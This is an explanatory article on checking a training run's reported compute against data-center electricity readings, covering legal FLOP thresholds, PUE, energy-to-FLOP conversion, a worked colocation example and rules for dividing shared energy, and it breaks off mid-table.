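# Separating one training run's energy from shared data-center loads

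## What a shared meter records and why it matters for training compute

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that computers perform to train an AI model. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. (Chip speed is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second.) Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, so lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York use training compute, based on figures from developers, to decide which models carry extra legal duties.

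An outsider can use electricity readings to check how much compute a training run used. Arithmetic on a chip takes energy, and for a known type of chip, the energy per operation stays within a fairly limited range. But a data center's meter rarely measures one training run alone. Its reading also includes energy used by chatbots answering customers, researchers' experiments, storage, cooling, idle machines and often the equipment of unrelated companies, and the total doesn't show how much went to each.

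The auditor is the outside party that checks the developer's report, and the declared run is the training run whose energy and compute the developer has reported. The operator is whoever controls the machines behind the meter, which may be the developer or a landlord. Before converting energy into FLOP, the auditor needs the run's attributed energy, which is the part of the metered total that a stated rule assigns to the run.

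### Why check reported compute against electricity

The EU AI Act sets the lowest of the legal thresholds. A general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, and this presumption brings the duties that apply to models with systemic risk. The European Commission can amend the threshold, but the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* still gives the same number in the text consolidated as at 27 July 2026.

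American state law sets the threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's governor signed an amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says it closely tracks the Californian law. The bill text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Both states add the compute from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other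 material modifications to that of the original run, so the energy of a single run corresponds to only part of the compute that the statutes regulate.

A developer near one of these thresholds has a reason to report a low number. Heim, Fist and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that self-reports may be unreliable for reasons like this, and that the European and American rules of the time lacked practical ways to check them, such as randomized inspections. They proposed that the companies renting out computing power check the reports, since they already hold billing and technical data on their customers' workloads. But many leading developers own their data centers or have close ties to the company that does, so the operator would not be independent of the developer it was checking.

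*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes how a regulator can use energy data to check a developer's reported training compute. The developer calculates the compute in two ways. One multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed the chips achieved. The other multiplies the number of active parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of training tokens (pieces of text) and by six. The regulator can then make its own estimate from the chip-hours implied by the run's energy consumption. The AI Act already obliges developers to document both the compute and the "known or estimated energy consumption" of their models, so the data for this check should exist.

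Erben and colleagues would treat a mismatch of more than tenfold between estimates as evidence of non-compliance. This standard is loose enough that a developer could report 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a run of 5 × 10^25, staying within the allowed mismatch and below the European threshold. They are lenient because honest estimates by the two routes can already differ by a factor of two. They also concede that the comparison cannot detect outright fraud, because every figure comes from the developer.

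The utility's meter is a partial exception to that last point, because the utility maintains it for billing and neither the developer nor its landlord records the readings. But any breakdown of the total downstream of that meter relies on instruments and records that the operator controls.

Power monitoring is more familiar as a way to find secret facilities than as a way to audit declared training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) categorizes the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements, five of which include power monitoring to find hidden capacity. For auditing declared runs, it lists only cryptographic proofs of training and rerunning declared workloads. It also includes power measurement inside a known facility, as one of several ways to monitor what the chips are doing. Auditing a declared run starts from an easier position than searching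 for a hidden one, because the auditor already knows that the run took place and where, and only has to determine its size.

### From the utility meter to the GPU

Grid electricity enters a data center through the utility meter, then passes through transformers, switchgear and an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries and electronics that supplies power during an outage. Feeders carry the electricity to the halls, where overhead bars or cables distribute it along the rows of racks. In each rack, a power distribution unit (PDU), similar to an industrial power strip, feeds the nodes. A node is one server, and in AI clusters of the H100 generation it usually holds eight GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic.

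A meter can sit at any of these points. A submeter sits below the utility meter and records a single tenant, hall, row or circuit. A meter one step up the chain also records loads that the lower meter misses.

| Where the meter sits | Loads that join at this level |
|---|---|
| Utility meter | Cooling plant, losses in transformers and the UPS, lighting and offices, all the other halls |
| Hall feed | Other rows, including other customers' where they share the hall; losses in the hall's wiring |
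| Row or circuit | Other racks: storage, network switches, machines on other jobs |
| Rack PDU | Other nodes in the rack, rack switches, sometimes cooling equipment fixed to the rack |
| Node | Processors that supervise the GPUs, memory, drives, network cards, fans, power-supply losses |
| GPU | The chip and its own memory |

*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) describes management software at Brookhaven National Laboratory that gathers readings from rack PDUs, branch circuits, transfer switches, the UPS, switchgear and transformers. Ratings are a poor substitute for such readings. The laboratory provisions 70 kW for a rack of five GPU nodes, but five nodes would draw about 40 kW at the power Latif and colleagues measured during language-model training.

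IT energy is the electricity that servers, storage and network equipment use, excluding cooling and power-conversion losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the standard way to relate IT energy to the utility reading, is total facility energy divided by IT energy. A site with a PUE of 1.25 uses a quarter of a kilowatt-hour on cooling and losses for every kilowatt-hour its IT equipment uses.

The boundary between the IT and facility sides of that ratio is less clear in practice than in the definition. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* that NVIDIA's eight-GPU server contains twelve fan modules, which cool the server but count as IT load because they draw their power through its plug. At Brookhaven, the heat exchanger on the rack door also draws its power from a PDU in the rack. If an operator replaces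 server fans with liquid cooling, some energy moves from the IT side to the facility side, and the PUE can rise even though the chips do the same arithmetic.

An operator can also misreport its PUE. The National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025) records the view of Adam Wierman of Caltech that PUE is fairly simple to measure and validate but open to manipulation. An operator who wants a run to look small would overstate PUE, which lowers the estimate of IT energy. If the utility meter records 100 GWh, a true PUE of 1.25 implies 80 GWh of IT energy, while a claimed PUE of 1.35 implies about 74 GWh.

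The utility meter also doesn't record electricity generated on site, and speakers at the same workshop noted that some data-center owners may build their own small power plants. An auditor has to add the output of any such plant to the meter reading to get the site's total.

### Converting energy into operations

Suppose the auditor has the run's IT energy. Turning it into FLOP takes the chip's peak speed, the power that a node draws per GPU, and the run's utilization, which is the arithmetic it performs as a share of the chips' published peak:

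FLOP per kWh = peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600 seconds ÷ node power per GPU in kW

The H100, the NVIDIA chip used as the example throughout, has a published peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Utilization in language-model training is typically between 20% and 60%, according to Erben and colleagues. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and some calculations cannot start until others finish. The estimate here uses 30% to 50%, which leaves out the extremes. At 30%, one GPU performs 989 × 10^12 × 0.3 × 3,600, or about 1.07 × 10^18 operations in an hour; at 50% it performs 1.78 × 10^18. If the node draws 1.05 kW per GPU, this works out to roughly **1.0 to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP per kWh of IT energy**. Using the full 20% to 60% would widen the range to between 0.7 and 2.0 × 10^18.

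The 1.05 kW figure needs to be checked against real machines, and two of the studies already mentioned make that possible. Latif and colleagues metered a single eight-GPU H100 node at Brookhaven under several workloads. Newkirk and colleagues combined those readings with published benchmark data from another company's cluster, including a run of a GPT-3-sized model on 64 nodes. They also divided the network's power among the nodes.

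| State of the node | kW per node | kW per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 | 0.23 |
| Training an image classifier, small batches | 4.68 | 0.59 |
| Training an image classifier, large batches | 6.26 | 0.78 |
| Training a GPT-3-sized model, 64 nodes | 7.67 | 0.96 |
| Training Llama2-13b, one node | 7.92 | 0.99 |
| Stress test of GPUs and processors together | 8.43 | 1.05 |
| Manufacturer's rating | 10.2 | 1.28 |

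(The 64-node figure is an average; the other measured figures for nodes under load are medians.)

The 1.05 kW figure matches the stress test and is 6% to 10% above what the two language-model runs drew. The excess leaves some room for storage and other supporting equipment outside the node, but it also makes the conversion slightly underestimate compute. At 0.96 kW, the same energy would support about a tenth more operations, which matters to an auditor who wants an upper bound. Using the manufacturer's rating would underestimate compute further. Koopmanschap and Barten provide a cruder cross-check by equating a 10 MW facility with about 10,000 H100s, or 1 kW each.

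The largest run among these measurements used 512 GPUs, far fewer than a frontier run uses, and Latif and colleagues warn that memory, processors, network cards and fans differ between vendors. Short jobs can also draw much less power than the table's training figures. In the data that Newkirk and colleagues used, a fine-tuning job that ran on 64 nodes for about two minutes averaged only 5.91 kW per node. An estimate for a newer chip needs that chip's own peak and its own measured power.

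Still, node power is a smaller uncertainty than how efficiently the run used its chips, as the image-classifier rows show. Latif and colleagues trained the same network on the same images for the same number of passes, changing only the batch size, the number of images the machine processes before each update of the model. With small batches, the node drew less power but took more than 26 hours and used 123 kWh. With large batches, it finished in about five hours and used 30 kWh. The energy differed by a factor of four even though the arithmetic was essentially the same. An auditor therefore cannot determine the number of operations from a kilowatt-hour reading alone and also needs evidence of how efficiently the run used its chips.

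The "GPU utilization" reported by monitoring software should not be used as that evidence, because it measures how much of the time the chip was busy. It averaged 93% in the Llama run at Brookhaven, but a chip can be busy all day while running at 40% of its peak arithmetic speed. The number format also matters because, as Erben and colleagues note, 8-bit arithmetic typically doubles the peak speed, so a run in that format could perform up to twice as many operations for the same energy.

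The same conversion can be reversed to estimate the energy needed to reach each legal threshold. A training run on H100s needs about 6 to 10 GWh of IT energy to reach 10^25 FLOP and about 59 to 98 GWh to reach 10^26. Erben and colleagues use the simple formula to estimate that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained on 16,384 H100s, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which would correspond to 22 to 37 GWh.

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines give some idea of how precise a regulator might want an estimate to be. Their annex on estimating training compute includes a hardware-based method. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a developer's estimate must be accurate to within 30%. If an auditor knows only that utilization was between 30% and 50%, the true value could be up to 25% above or below the 40% midpoint. This uncertainty uses up most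 of the margin before counting any error in separating the training run's energy from other loads.

### The worked site

The worked example is an invented colocation facility, a building where several customers rent space and power for their own machines. One customer is an AI developer with a suite of 20,000 H100s. Over 90 days, the utility meter records 100 GWh, and the facility's PUE is 1.25.

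| Load | Energy over 90 days (GWh) | Average power (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| **Utility meter** | **100** | **46.3** |
| Cooling and power-conversion losses | 20 | 9.3 |
| **IT energy** | **80** | **37.0** |
| Other tenants | 40 | 18.5 |
| **Developer's suite** | **40** | **18.5** |
| – Declared run | 18 | 8.3 |
| – Inference (answering users' requests) | 10 | 4.6 |
| – Research jobs | 8 | 3.7 |
| – Storage and network | 2 | 0.9 |
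| – Unallocated idle GPUs | 2 | 0.9 |

The declared run's 18 GWh includes 1.8 GWh used for failed or repeated work. Large runs save their progress at intervals. When a machine breaks, the run restarts from the last saved point and repeats the work done since, so the meter records energy for both the original work and the repeat.

The numbers are round but consistent. At the idle power in the Brookhaven measurements, about 4,000 GPUs left unused for all 90 days would use 2 GWh. The other 16,000, at 1.05 kW each, would use 36.3 GWh, compared with the table's 36 GWh for the run, inference and research. A real suite with this much inference would probably use less, since inference tends to draw less power than training. The declared run's share corresponds to roughly 7,900 GPUs running continuously.

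An auditor would have to assemble this table from several sources. The utility can supply the top line, and the operator supplies the PUE. Dividing the energy between tenants requires submeters, and dividing it within the suite requires the developer's job records or whatever can be inferred about the jobs from power readings. Whether the run should also be assigned part of the energy used by cooling, storage and idle machines depends on accounting rules rather than measurement.

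An auditor who knew only the meter reading and the PUE could not rule out that the declared run used all 80 GWh of IT energy, which is within the range a 10^26 FLOP run would need. The run actually used 18 GWh, well below that range but well above the 6 to 10 GWh that corresponds to the European threshold.

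## Deciding which energy counts as the run's

"The run's energy" has more than one correct value, even with perfect meters and accurate job records. At the worked site, people could accept every line of the energy inventory and still disagree about how much belongs to the declared run. One person might leave out the energy used for work lost in crashes, while another might add a share of the cooling energy. The auditor has to choose a rule before attributing any energy, and the right rule depends on what the figure is for.

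### Four figures for one run

| Energy | What it includes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 16.2 GWh | The run's jobs, minus 1.8 GWh of failed or repeated work | How much electricity went into training steps that the final model kept? |
| 18 GWh | All the run's jobs | How much electricity did the machines use while working on the run? |
| 20 GWh | All the run's jobs, plus half of the suite's storage, network and idle energy | What is the run's share of the suite's IT energy? |
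| 25 GWh | The 20 GWh multiplied by the PUE of 1.25 | What is the run's share of the energy at the utility meter? |

The 20 GWh figure depends on how we divide the energy that no job used directly. The run used 18 of the 36 GWh that went to the suite's active jobs, so a proportional rule assigns it half of the 4 GWh that went to storage, network equipment and idle GPUs. Multiplying the 20 GWh by the PUE then adds 5 GWh for cooling and power-conversion losses.

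The 16.2 and 18 GWh figures correspond to the two ways a developer can calculate training compute. The formula based on parameters and tokens counts only the text that the finished model learned from, so it leaves out computation lost in a crash and corresponds to 16.2 GWh. The chip-hours method counts all the time the GPUs spent on the run, including repeated work, and corresponds to 18 GWh. An auditor who compared 18 GWh with a parameter-based estimate would find 11% more energy than expected, even though nobody had misreported anything.

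### Matching the energy to the conversion factor

The conversion factor of 1.0 to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP per kWh also covers only the energy used by nodes, because it assumes a node power of 1.05 kW per GPU. That figure excludes chillers, transformers and idle machines elsewhere in the suite, so the factor applies to the 18 GWh that the run's own nodes used.

At the top of the range, 18 GWh allows 3.05 × 10^25 FLOP. Using 25 GWh instead gives 4.24 × 10^25 FLOP, which overstates the upper bound by 39%. The PUE inflates the result by 25% and the idle and storage energy by another 11%, and the two errors multiply.

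An upper bound that is 39% too high is still valid, but it is less useful. The error is larger than the 30% accuracy that the European Commission's guidelines expect of a developer's own estimate. For a smaller run, the error could also matter legally. If the run's nodes used 5 GWh, it performed at most 0.85 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. With the same overheads, its share at the utility meter would be 6.9 GWh, and using that figure would raise the upper bound to 1.18 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

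The same mistake does more harm to a lower bound. If the declared run at the site in the worked example achieved 30% utilization, it performed about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. An auditor who started from 25 GWh would calculate a minimum of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP and accuse a truthful developer of under-reporting.

The 25 GWh figure is safe to use if the factor includes the same overheads. Power per GPU is then 1.46 kW instead of 1.05 kW, and the upper bound returns to 3.05 × 10^25. The AI Act's duty to document energy consumption does not by itself specify which of the four figures a developer should report, so the auditor has to ask what the reported figure includes.

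### Dividing energy that several users share

Both steps from 18 to 25 GWh used proportional division, in which each user's share of a common load is proportional to its own consumption. Equal division instead gives every user the same share. Marginal division assigns each user the energy the site would save if that user alone left. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in the early 1950s, assigns each user the energy it would add to the total if users arrived one at a time, averaged over every possible order of arrival.

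Suppose two tenants draw 10 MW and 20 MW through the same power equipment, which loses 0.3 + 0.001P² MW, where P is their combined load in megawatts. The equipment loses the 0.3 MW whenever it is switched on, whatever the load. The other term grows with the square of the load because electrical heating grows with the square of the current. At 30 MW the equipment loses 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 MW. It would lose 0.4 MW with only the 10 MW tenant and 0.7 MW with only the 20 MW tenant.

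With only two tenants, there are two orders of arrival:

| Order of arrival | Added by the 10 MW tenant | Added by the 20 MW tenant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW tenant first | 0.4 MW | 0.8 MW |
| 20 MW tenant first | 0.5 MW | 0.7 MW |
| Average (Shapley share) | 0.45 MW | 0.75 MW |

The four rules then divide the same loss as follows:

| Rule | 10 MW tenant | 20 MW tenant | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.6 MW | 0.6 MW | 1.2 MW |
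| Proportional | 0.4 MW | 0.8 MW | 1.2 MW |
| Marginal | 0.5 MW | 0.8 MW | 1.3 MW |
| Shapley | 0.45 MW | 0.75 MW | 1.2 MW |

The marginal shares add up to 0.1 MW more than the 1.2 MW the equipment loses. Of that 1.2 MW, 0.4 MW arises only because both tenants are present, and the marginal rule assigns that full amount to each of them. It assigns the fixed 0.3 MW to neither, since the equipment would stay on if either one left. If the fixed loss were above 0.4 MW, the marginal shares would add up to less than the total.

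The proportional and Shapley rules differ only in how they treat the fixed loss. Both divide the variable 0.9 MW into 0.3 and 0.6 MW. The proportional rule divides the fixed 0.3 MW into 0.1 and 0.2 MW, while the Shapley rule divides it into two parts of 0.15 MW.

This makes the Shapley result depend on who counts as a user. If the larger tenant's 20 MW load is counted as two users of 10 MW each, the fixed loss splits three ways, and the tenant's share rises from 0.75 MW to 0.8 MW even though its equipment hasn't changed.

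The disagreement is small compared with the tenants' consumption. Over 90 days, 0.05 MW comes to about 0.1 GWh, or 0.25% of the 43 GWh that the larger tenant's equipment would use. An auditor estimating compute would make a much bigger error by including the losses at all than by using the wrong rule to divide them.

### Shapley accounting in data centers

Islam and Ren applied the Shapley value to this kind of loss in *A New Perspective on Energy Accounting in Multi-Tenant Data Centers*. Colocation operators can meter each tenant's servers but can measure only the total loss in shared cooling and power equipment. They usually split this loss among tenants according to each tenant's energy use or reserved power capacity.

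Islam and Ren argue that these methods are unfair and define fairness by four conditions. The shares must add up to the total. Users who always add the same amount to the total must get equal shares, and a user who adds nothing must get no share. Shares calculated separately for different periods or pieces of equipment must add up to the user's overall share. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four conditions.

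Islam and Ren modeled three tenants using loss measurements from a real UPS to show that existing methods fail. Two of the tenants contributed equally to the losses, but every energy-based or capacity-based method assigned them different amounts. The discrepancy comes from the fixed loss, which is often a large part of the total. Backup equipment is usually duplicated, so each unit often runs below 40% of its capacity. At 40% load, the fixed loss is more than three-quarters of the total under the UPS formula they used.

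An exact Shapley calculation needs the loss for every possible combination of tenants, and the number of combinations doubles with each tenant added. For 18 tenants, the calculation took Islam and Ren more than 20 minutes. They showed that if the loss is a quadratic function of the load, the Shapley shares follow a simple formula that splits the fixed loss equally and the rest in proportion to energy use. In a simulated month with 12 tenants, this formula came within 2% of the exact result. Their model usually treats each rack as a separate tenant, so a customer with a large cluster is assigned many of the equal shares.

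Energy is harder to divide in cloud data centers, because programs on the same server slow each other down. Han, Kakadia and colleagues (2025), in *Fair-CO2*, took the Shapley value as the correct way to divide a cloud's carbon emissions and measured how far common methods departed from it. They found that ignoring interference between programs caused errors of more than 30%. In one pairing, a program took 87% longer than it did alone, while its neighbor took only 39% longer. Dividing emissions by running time would assign the first program the emissions from a delay its neighbor caused. Large training runs usually have whole nodes to themselves, which avoids most of this problem.

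For data centers with millions of programs, Han and colleagues apply the Shapley calculation to periods of time rather than individual programs, so that resource use is assigned more emissions when demand is high. They acknowledge that this can assign too much of the emissions from manufacturing the hardware to long-running programs. A training run that lasts for weeks is clearly at risk of this error.

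Researchers have also tested the rules against physical measurements, though only for inference. A GPU answers many users' requests at once, and its power sensor records only the total. In *Request-Level Energy Attribution for Batched LLM Serving*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) took groups of eight requests, ran all 255 non-empty subsets of each group and measured the energy each subset used. They then calculated exact Shapley shares and compared them with the common practice of dividing energy in proportion to token counts. Token counts assigned roughly a quarter of the energy to the wrong requests.

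Much the same team explained the error in later work. Each time the GPU processes a batch, it reads the model's parameters from memory once, however many requests are waiting, as Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches*, found by measuring energy step by step. Token counts miss this shared cost. They charged one request with a long prompt and a short answer 356 joules, when its Shapley share was 127. The team's formula charges each request for its own processing plus an equal part of the shared cost of every step it takes part in. For requests that start together, its error was 0.4% to 4.3%, compared with 13.4% to 61.3% for token counts. (The measure counts each misplaced joule twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra.)

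Shapley shares are awkward for checking compute because a training run's share can change with what other customers do, even when its arithmetic stays the same. In these measurements, when the researchers moved 32 requests from a batch of their own into a batch of 256, the fair shares of those requests fell to between 29% and 86% of what they had been. Similarly, the 10 MW tenant's share of the power losses is 0.4 MW alone and 0.45 MW with a neighbor.

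### Baseload power as a policy choice

Baseload is the power that equipment draws whether or not it is doing useful work. Guan, Bashir and colleagues (2023) call its attribution "largely a subjective policy choice" in their paper on *WattScope*, a system that estimates the power of individual programs from a server's total. Power readings can establish how large the baseload is, but not who should be responsible for it. The researchers' test server drew 105 W when idle and 175 W at its peak, so baseload was 60% of peak power, and they give a general range of 30% to 70%. They divide baseload according to how much of the server each program uses, but note that an equal split would also be possible.

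Other systems treat idle power differently. *FaasMeter* (2024), which covers services that run short pieces of code on demand, splits idle power equally among the active pieces, though it acknowledges that this may seem unfair. *Carbon accounting in the Cloud* (2024) describes an approach at Google that assigns the idle power of shared internal services to the customers who use them.

*Enabling users to work sustainably on shared institute computing resources* (Eich, Erdmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system on a physics cluster in Aachen that shows users two results. One divides a machine's overhead energy among the jobs by running time. The other assigns the full overhead to every job, as if each user had a private workstation, so it counts the same energy more than once when jobs overlap. The researchers say that each view reflects a different principle of fairness.

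Even the two studies of inference requests treated idle power differently. The earlier study, which measured groups of eight, subtracted the GPU's idle power and left it unassigned. The later study counted idle power while the GPU was serving requests and excluded it only in the gaps between them. In its experiments, idle power made up 24% to 46% of the energy counted.

The choice would also have a large effect on the declared run. At 1.05 kW per GPU, its 18 GWh corresponds to about 17 million GPU-hours. The Brookhaven node drew 0.23 kW per GPU when idle, so subtracting baseload would remove about 4 GWh and leave 14 GWh. But the 1.05 kW in the conversion factor includes baseload, so an auditor who applied that factor to the 14 GWh would underestimate compute by 22%.

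### Boundaries in published footprints

BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, has some of the most detailed early accounts of a model's footprint. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, reports that training used 433 MWh and emitted about 25 tons of carbon dioxide. A separate study by Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, gives 24.7 tonnes when counting only dynamic power, which is the power that the computation itself adds. It gives 50.5 tonnes when counting everything from equipment manufacturing to the energy used in operation. An auditor could not convert the larger figure back into electricity, because part of it comes from manufacturing.

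Both BLOOM totals cover only the final training run. The *BLOOM* paper estimates that this run caused about 37% of the project's computing emissions, and that trial runs, evaluation and other work caused the rest. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) leaves out preliminary runs, although it cites research finding that they can account for at least half of the total footprint. At the worked site, the model's footprint would include some of the 8 GWh of research jobs only if work outside the final run were counted.

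Meta's *LLaMA* (2023) uses a different boundary. It calculates energy by multiplying GPU-hours by the power of a GPU and by PUE, and from that energy it estimates BLOOM's emissions at 27 tons of CO2 equivalent. The formula includes the data center's cooling but has no separate term for the processors, memory and network equipment around the GPUs. An auditor would have to divide the energy figure by the PUE and add the energy used by the rest of the node before using it to estimate compute.

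Google used a much broader boundary for its Gemini assistant. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, calculated that the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025:

| Component | Energy per prompt (Wh) |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 |
| Idle machines reserved for the service | 0.02 |
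| Cooling and other data-center overhead | 0.02 |

A narrower method, similar to those in earlier studies, gave 0.10 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues cite this 2.4-fold difference to argue for a common boundary, but the boundary explains only part of the difference. The narrower method counts only the AI chips and samples only the most efficient tenth of Google's data centers, where the chips used 0.10 Wh per prompt instead of 0.14. Widening the boundary without changing the sample multiplies the result by about 1.7.

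Google assigns idle machines to the service that needs them in reserve. Under this rule, how much of the 2 GWh of idle energy at the worked site counts as the run's would depend on why the developer kept those GPUs free. If they were spares for the declared run, the run would get all 2 GWh, and its share at the utility meter would be 26.25 GWh. If they were there to handle surges in user traffic, it would get none, and its share would be 23.75 GWh. The usual figure of 25 GWh is halfway between these two. Choosing among the three figures requires evidence of the developer's plans, which meters can't provide.

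### Choosing a rule for a footprint and for a compute bound

An environmental footprint should include the run's share of cooling, losses, storage and idle machines, because the site uses that energy to make the run possible. All users' shares should also add up to the metered total, so that no energy is left out or counted twice. The proportional and Shapley rules both meet this requirement. Proportional division is the sensible default for most footprints, because the auditor can reproduce it from meter readings and the result does not depend on whether a customer is counted as one user or several. The Shapley rule is worth the extra work where fixed energy use is large and users differ greatly in size. At the example site, the proportional footprint is 25 GWh, excluding any preliminary runs and emissions from manufacturing.

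Marginal division suits a different environmental question, which is how much electricity the site would have saved without the run. That saving could be well below 25 GWh if the storage and spare machines would have stayed on anyway.

For a compute bound, the auditor should use the 18 GWh consumed by the nodes that worked on the run, with a conversion factor measured at the same boundary. Storage, chillers and idle GPUs perform no training arithmetic, so adding a fair share of their energy would count operations that never took place. The 18 GWh includes 1.8 GWh of failed and repeated work, because the chips did perform that arithmetic. An auditor who wants only the operations behind the finished model can subtract this and use 16.2 GWh.

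Fair division also fails when the auditor doubts the operator's labels. Suppose the operator says that 4 GWh went to storage and idle machines but cannot prove it. Assigning half of that energy to the run would bring its total to 20 GWh, which is too high if the claim is true and possibly too low if it is false, because all 4 GWh might then have supported training. A safe upper bound has to include the full 4 GWh until the auditor has evidence to exclude it, which raises the run's possible energy to 22 GWh and its possible compute to 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

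## Measuring one tenant in a colocation facility

The landlord of a colocation facility runs the power and cooling, and the tenants run the servers. This helps an auditor because electricity passes from the landlord to each tenant through a fixed set of circuits, which the landlord often meters for billing. At the worked site, meters on those circuits could separate the developer's 40 GWh from the other tenants' 40 GWh.

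A guide from the equipment maker Caterpillar, *Data center co-location electrical system design*, compares a colocation building to a hotel for server cabinets. The landlord owns the land, the building and the electrical and mechanical equipment. Some landlords also supply servers, according to Mission Critical Magazine's *Colocation power supply and billing disputes*. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) calls this co-hosting and defines it separately from colocation. A co-hosting landlord may know which customer had which machines and when. An ordinary colocation landlord has no access to its tenants' equipment, according to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the trade association EUDCA.

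The tenant named on the lease may not be the AI developer. Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026), in *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*, describe specialist companies that build campuses and lease them to the largest cloud providers, and warn that such arrangements make it hard to attribute responsibility for energy. If the AI developer rents machines from the cloud provider, the auditor needs both the lease and the rental contract to connect a hall to a training run.

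### What a power bill records

A retail customer rents racks or a locked cage in a hall shared with other customers, while a wholesale customer usually rents a whole hall or building. The Uptime Institute (2025), which advises data-center operators, notes that these terms describe how a provider prices and packages its space more than what kind of customer it serves. An auditor therefore has to read the contract to find out what the landlord measured.

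Many retail contracts charge for reserved capacity. H5 Data Centers' *Data Center FAQ's* describes a model in which the customer gets a circuit breaker of a set size and pays the same price whether or not it uses the power. Channel Futures' *Data Center Billing* lists four ways that providers define a billed kilowatt. The table applies them to a rack that draws a steady 12 kW. The rack has two 20 kW circuits, A and B, so that it keeps running if one fails.

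| Basis of the bill | Billed power (kW) | Energy this would imply over 90 days (MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Full breaker capacity, A and B | 40 | 86.4 |
| Full breaker capacity, A only | 20 | 43.2 |
| 80% of breaker capacity, A only | 16 | 34.6 |
| Metered consumption | 12 | 25.9 |

An auditor who mistook a capacity bill for a measurement would overstate the rack's energy by a factor of 3.3. Capacity bills are useful only for showing the most power a tenant could have drawn without tripping a breaker. To calculate that limit, the auditor counts only one circuit of each pair, since either must be able to carry the full load alone.

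Wholesale tenants usually pay for metered use, which produces dated meter readings. Telehouse's *Metered Power Solutions* compares this billing to a household utility bill. But the invoice total may not be proportional to energy. Morgan Lewis' *Activating the Colo Model* (2026), a law firm's guide to these contracts, advises the parties to consider overage charges and billing changes during outages. Equinix's *Power allocation usage and policy update* describes an all-inclusive charge for customers whose minimum commitment equals their full power allocation. The auditor should therefore ask for the meter readings behind the invoice.

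Some buildings have no electricity readings for individual tenants. Mission Critical Magazine's *Lease requirements for tenants with data centers* covers server rooms in ordinary office buildings, where the landlord typically receives a single utility bill and may include electricity in the rent.

A billing meter has an advantage as evidence when the landlord charges by the kilowatt-hour, because both sides have a reason to catch errors. The landlord loses money if the meter reads low, and the tenant overpays if it reads high. This safeguard disappears if the developer owns the landlord or the contract charges a flat rate.

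### Tracing every feed

The auditor starts with the single-line diagram, an engineering drawing of the circuits between the utility connection and the racks. Landlords add and move circuits over the years, so someone also has to walk the route and compare the drawing with the equipment.

The auditor uses the diagram to list every feed that enters the tenant's space. Suppose the developer's suite at the worked site has eight feeds in four pairs, each with an A side and a B side supplied by separate UPS systems. Each server has several power supplies, some on A and some on B, and both sides normally carry part of the load. The correct total is therefore the sum of the A and B readings for each interval. Treating the B feeds as unused spares would miss about half the energy, and doubling the A readings is unreliable because the two sides rarely carry exactly equal loads. In this example, the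 eight feeds average 2.3 MW each, or 5 GWh per feed over the 90 days.

Next, the auditor matches each feed to a submeter and notes who controls that meter. *Colo Rental Rates are Rising*, an article by the software vendor Sunbird, recommends that tenants use rack PDUs with built-in meters and compare their readings with the landlord's bills. At sites like Equinix's, where customers own the power strips in their racks, the tenant supplies the rack readings and the landlord supplies any upstream readings. If the auditor suspects the developer, the upstream readings are better evidence. An electrician can add a meter to a feed that lacks one, but for a run that has already finished, the auditor depends on whatever readings the landlord kept.

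The readings also need a common clock. For a 90-day total, an error of one hour at the start or end hardly matters, since the suite uses 18.5 MWh in an hour, or about 0.05% of its total. Mismatched billing periods can cause larger errors. If the bills cover five days outside the audit period, they add 2.2 GWh, or nearly 6%. Clock errors also matter when the auditor subtracts one power trace from another. If a neighbor's load falls by 5 MW and its meter's clock is an hour slow, the meter records the fall an hour too early. For that hour, the subtraction shows the developer's load 5 MW too high.

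Finally, the auditor adds up the energy of all the tenants and compares the sum with the building's IT energy. At the worked site, 40 GWh for the suite plus 40 GWh for the other tenants should equal 80 GWh. If each of the three totals could be off by 1%, they could disagree by as much as 1.6 GWh even when every load is counted. A missing load could therefore use up to roughly 1.6 GWh without being noticed, which is enough for up to 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

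### Faults that change the total

The following faults would each affect the suite's reading differently:

| Fault | Example at the worked site | Reading for the suite |
|---|---|---|
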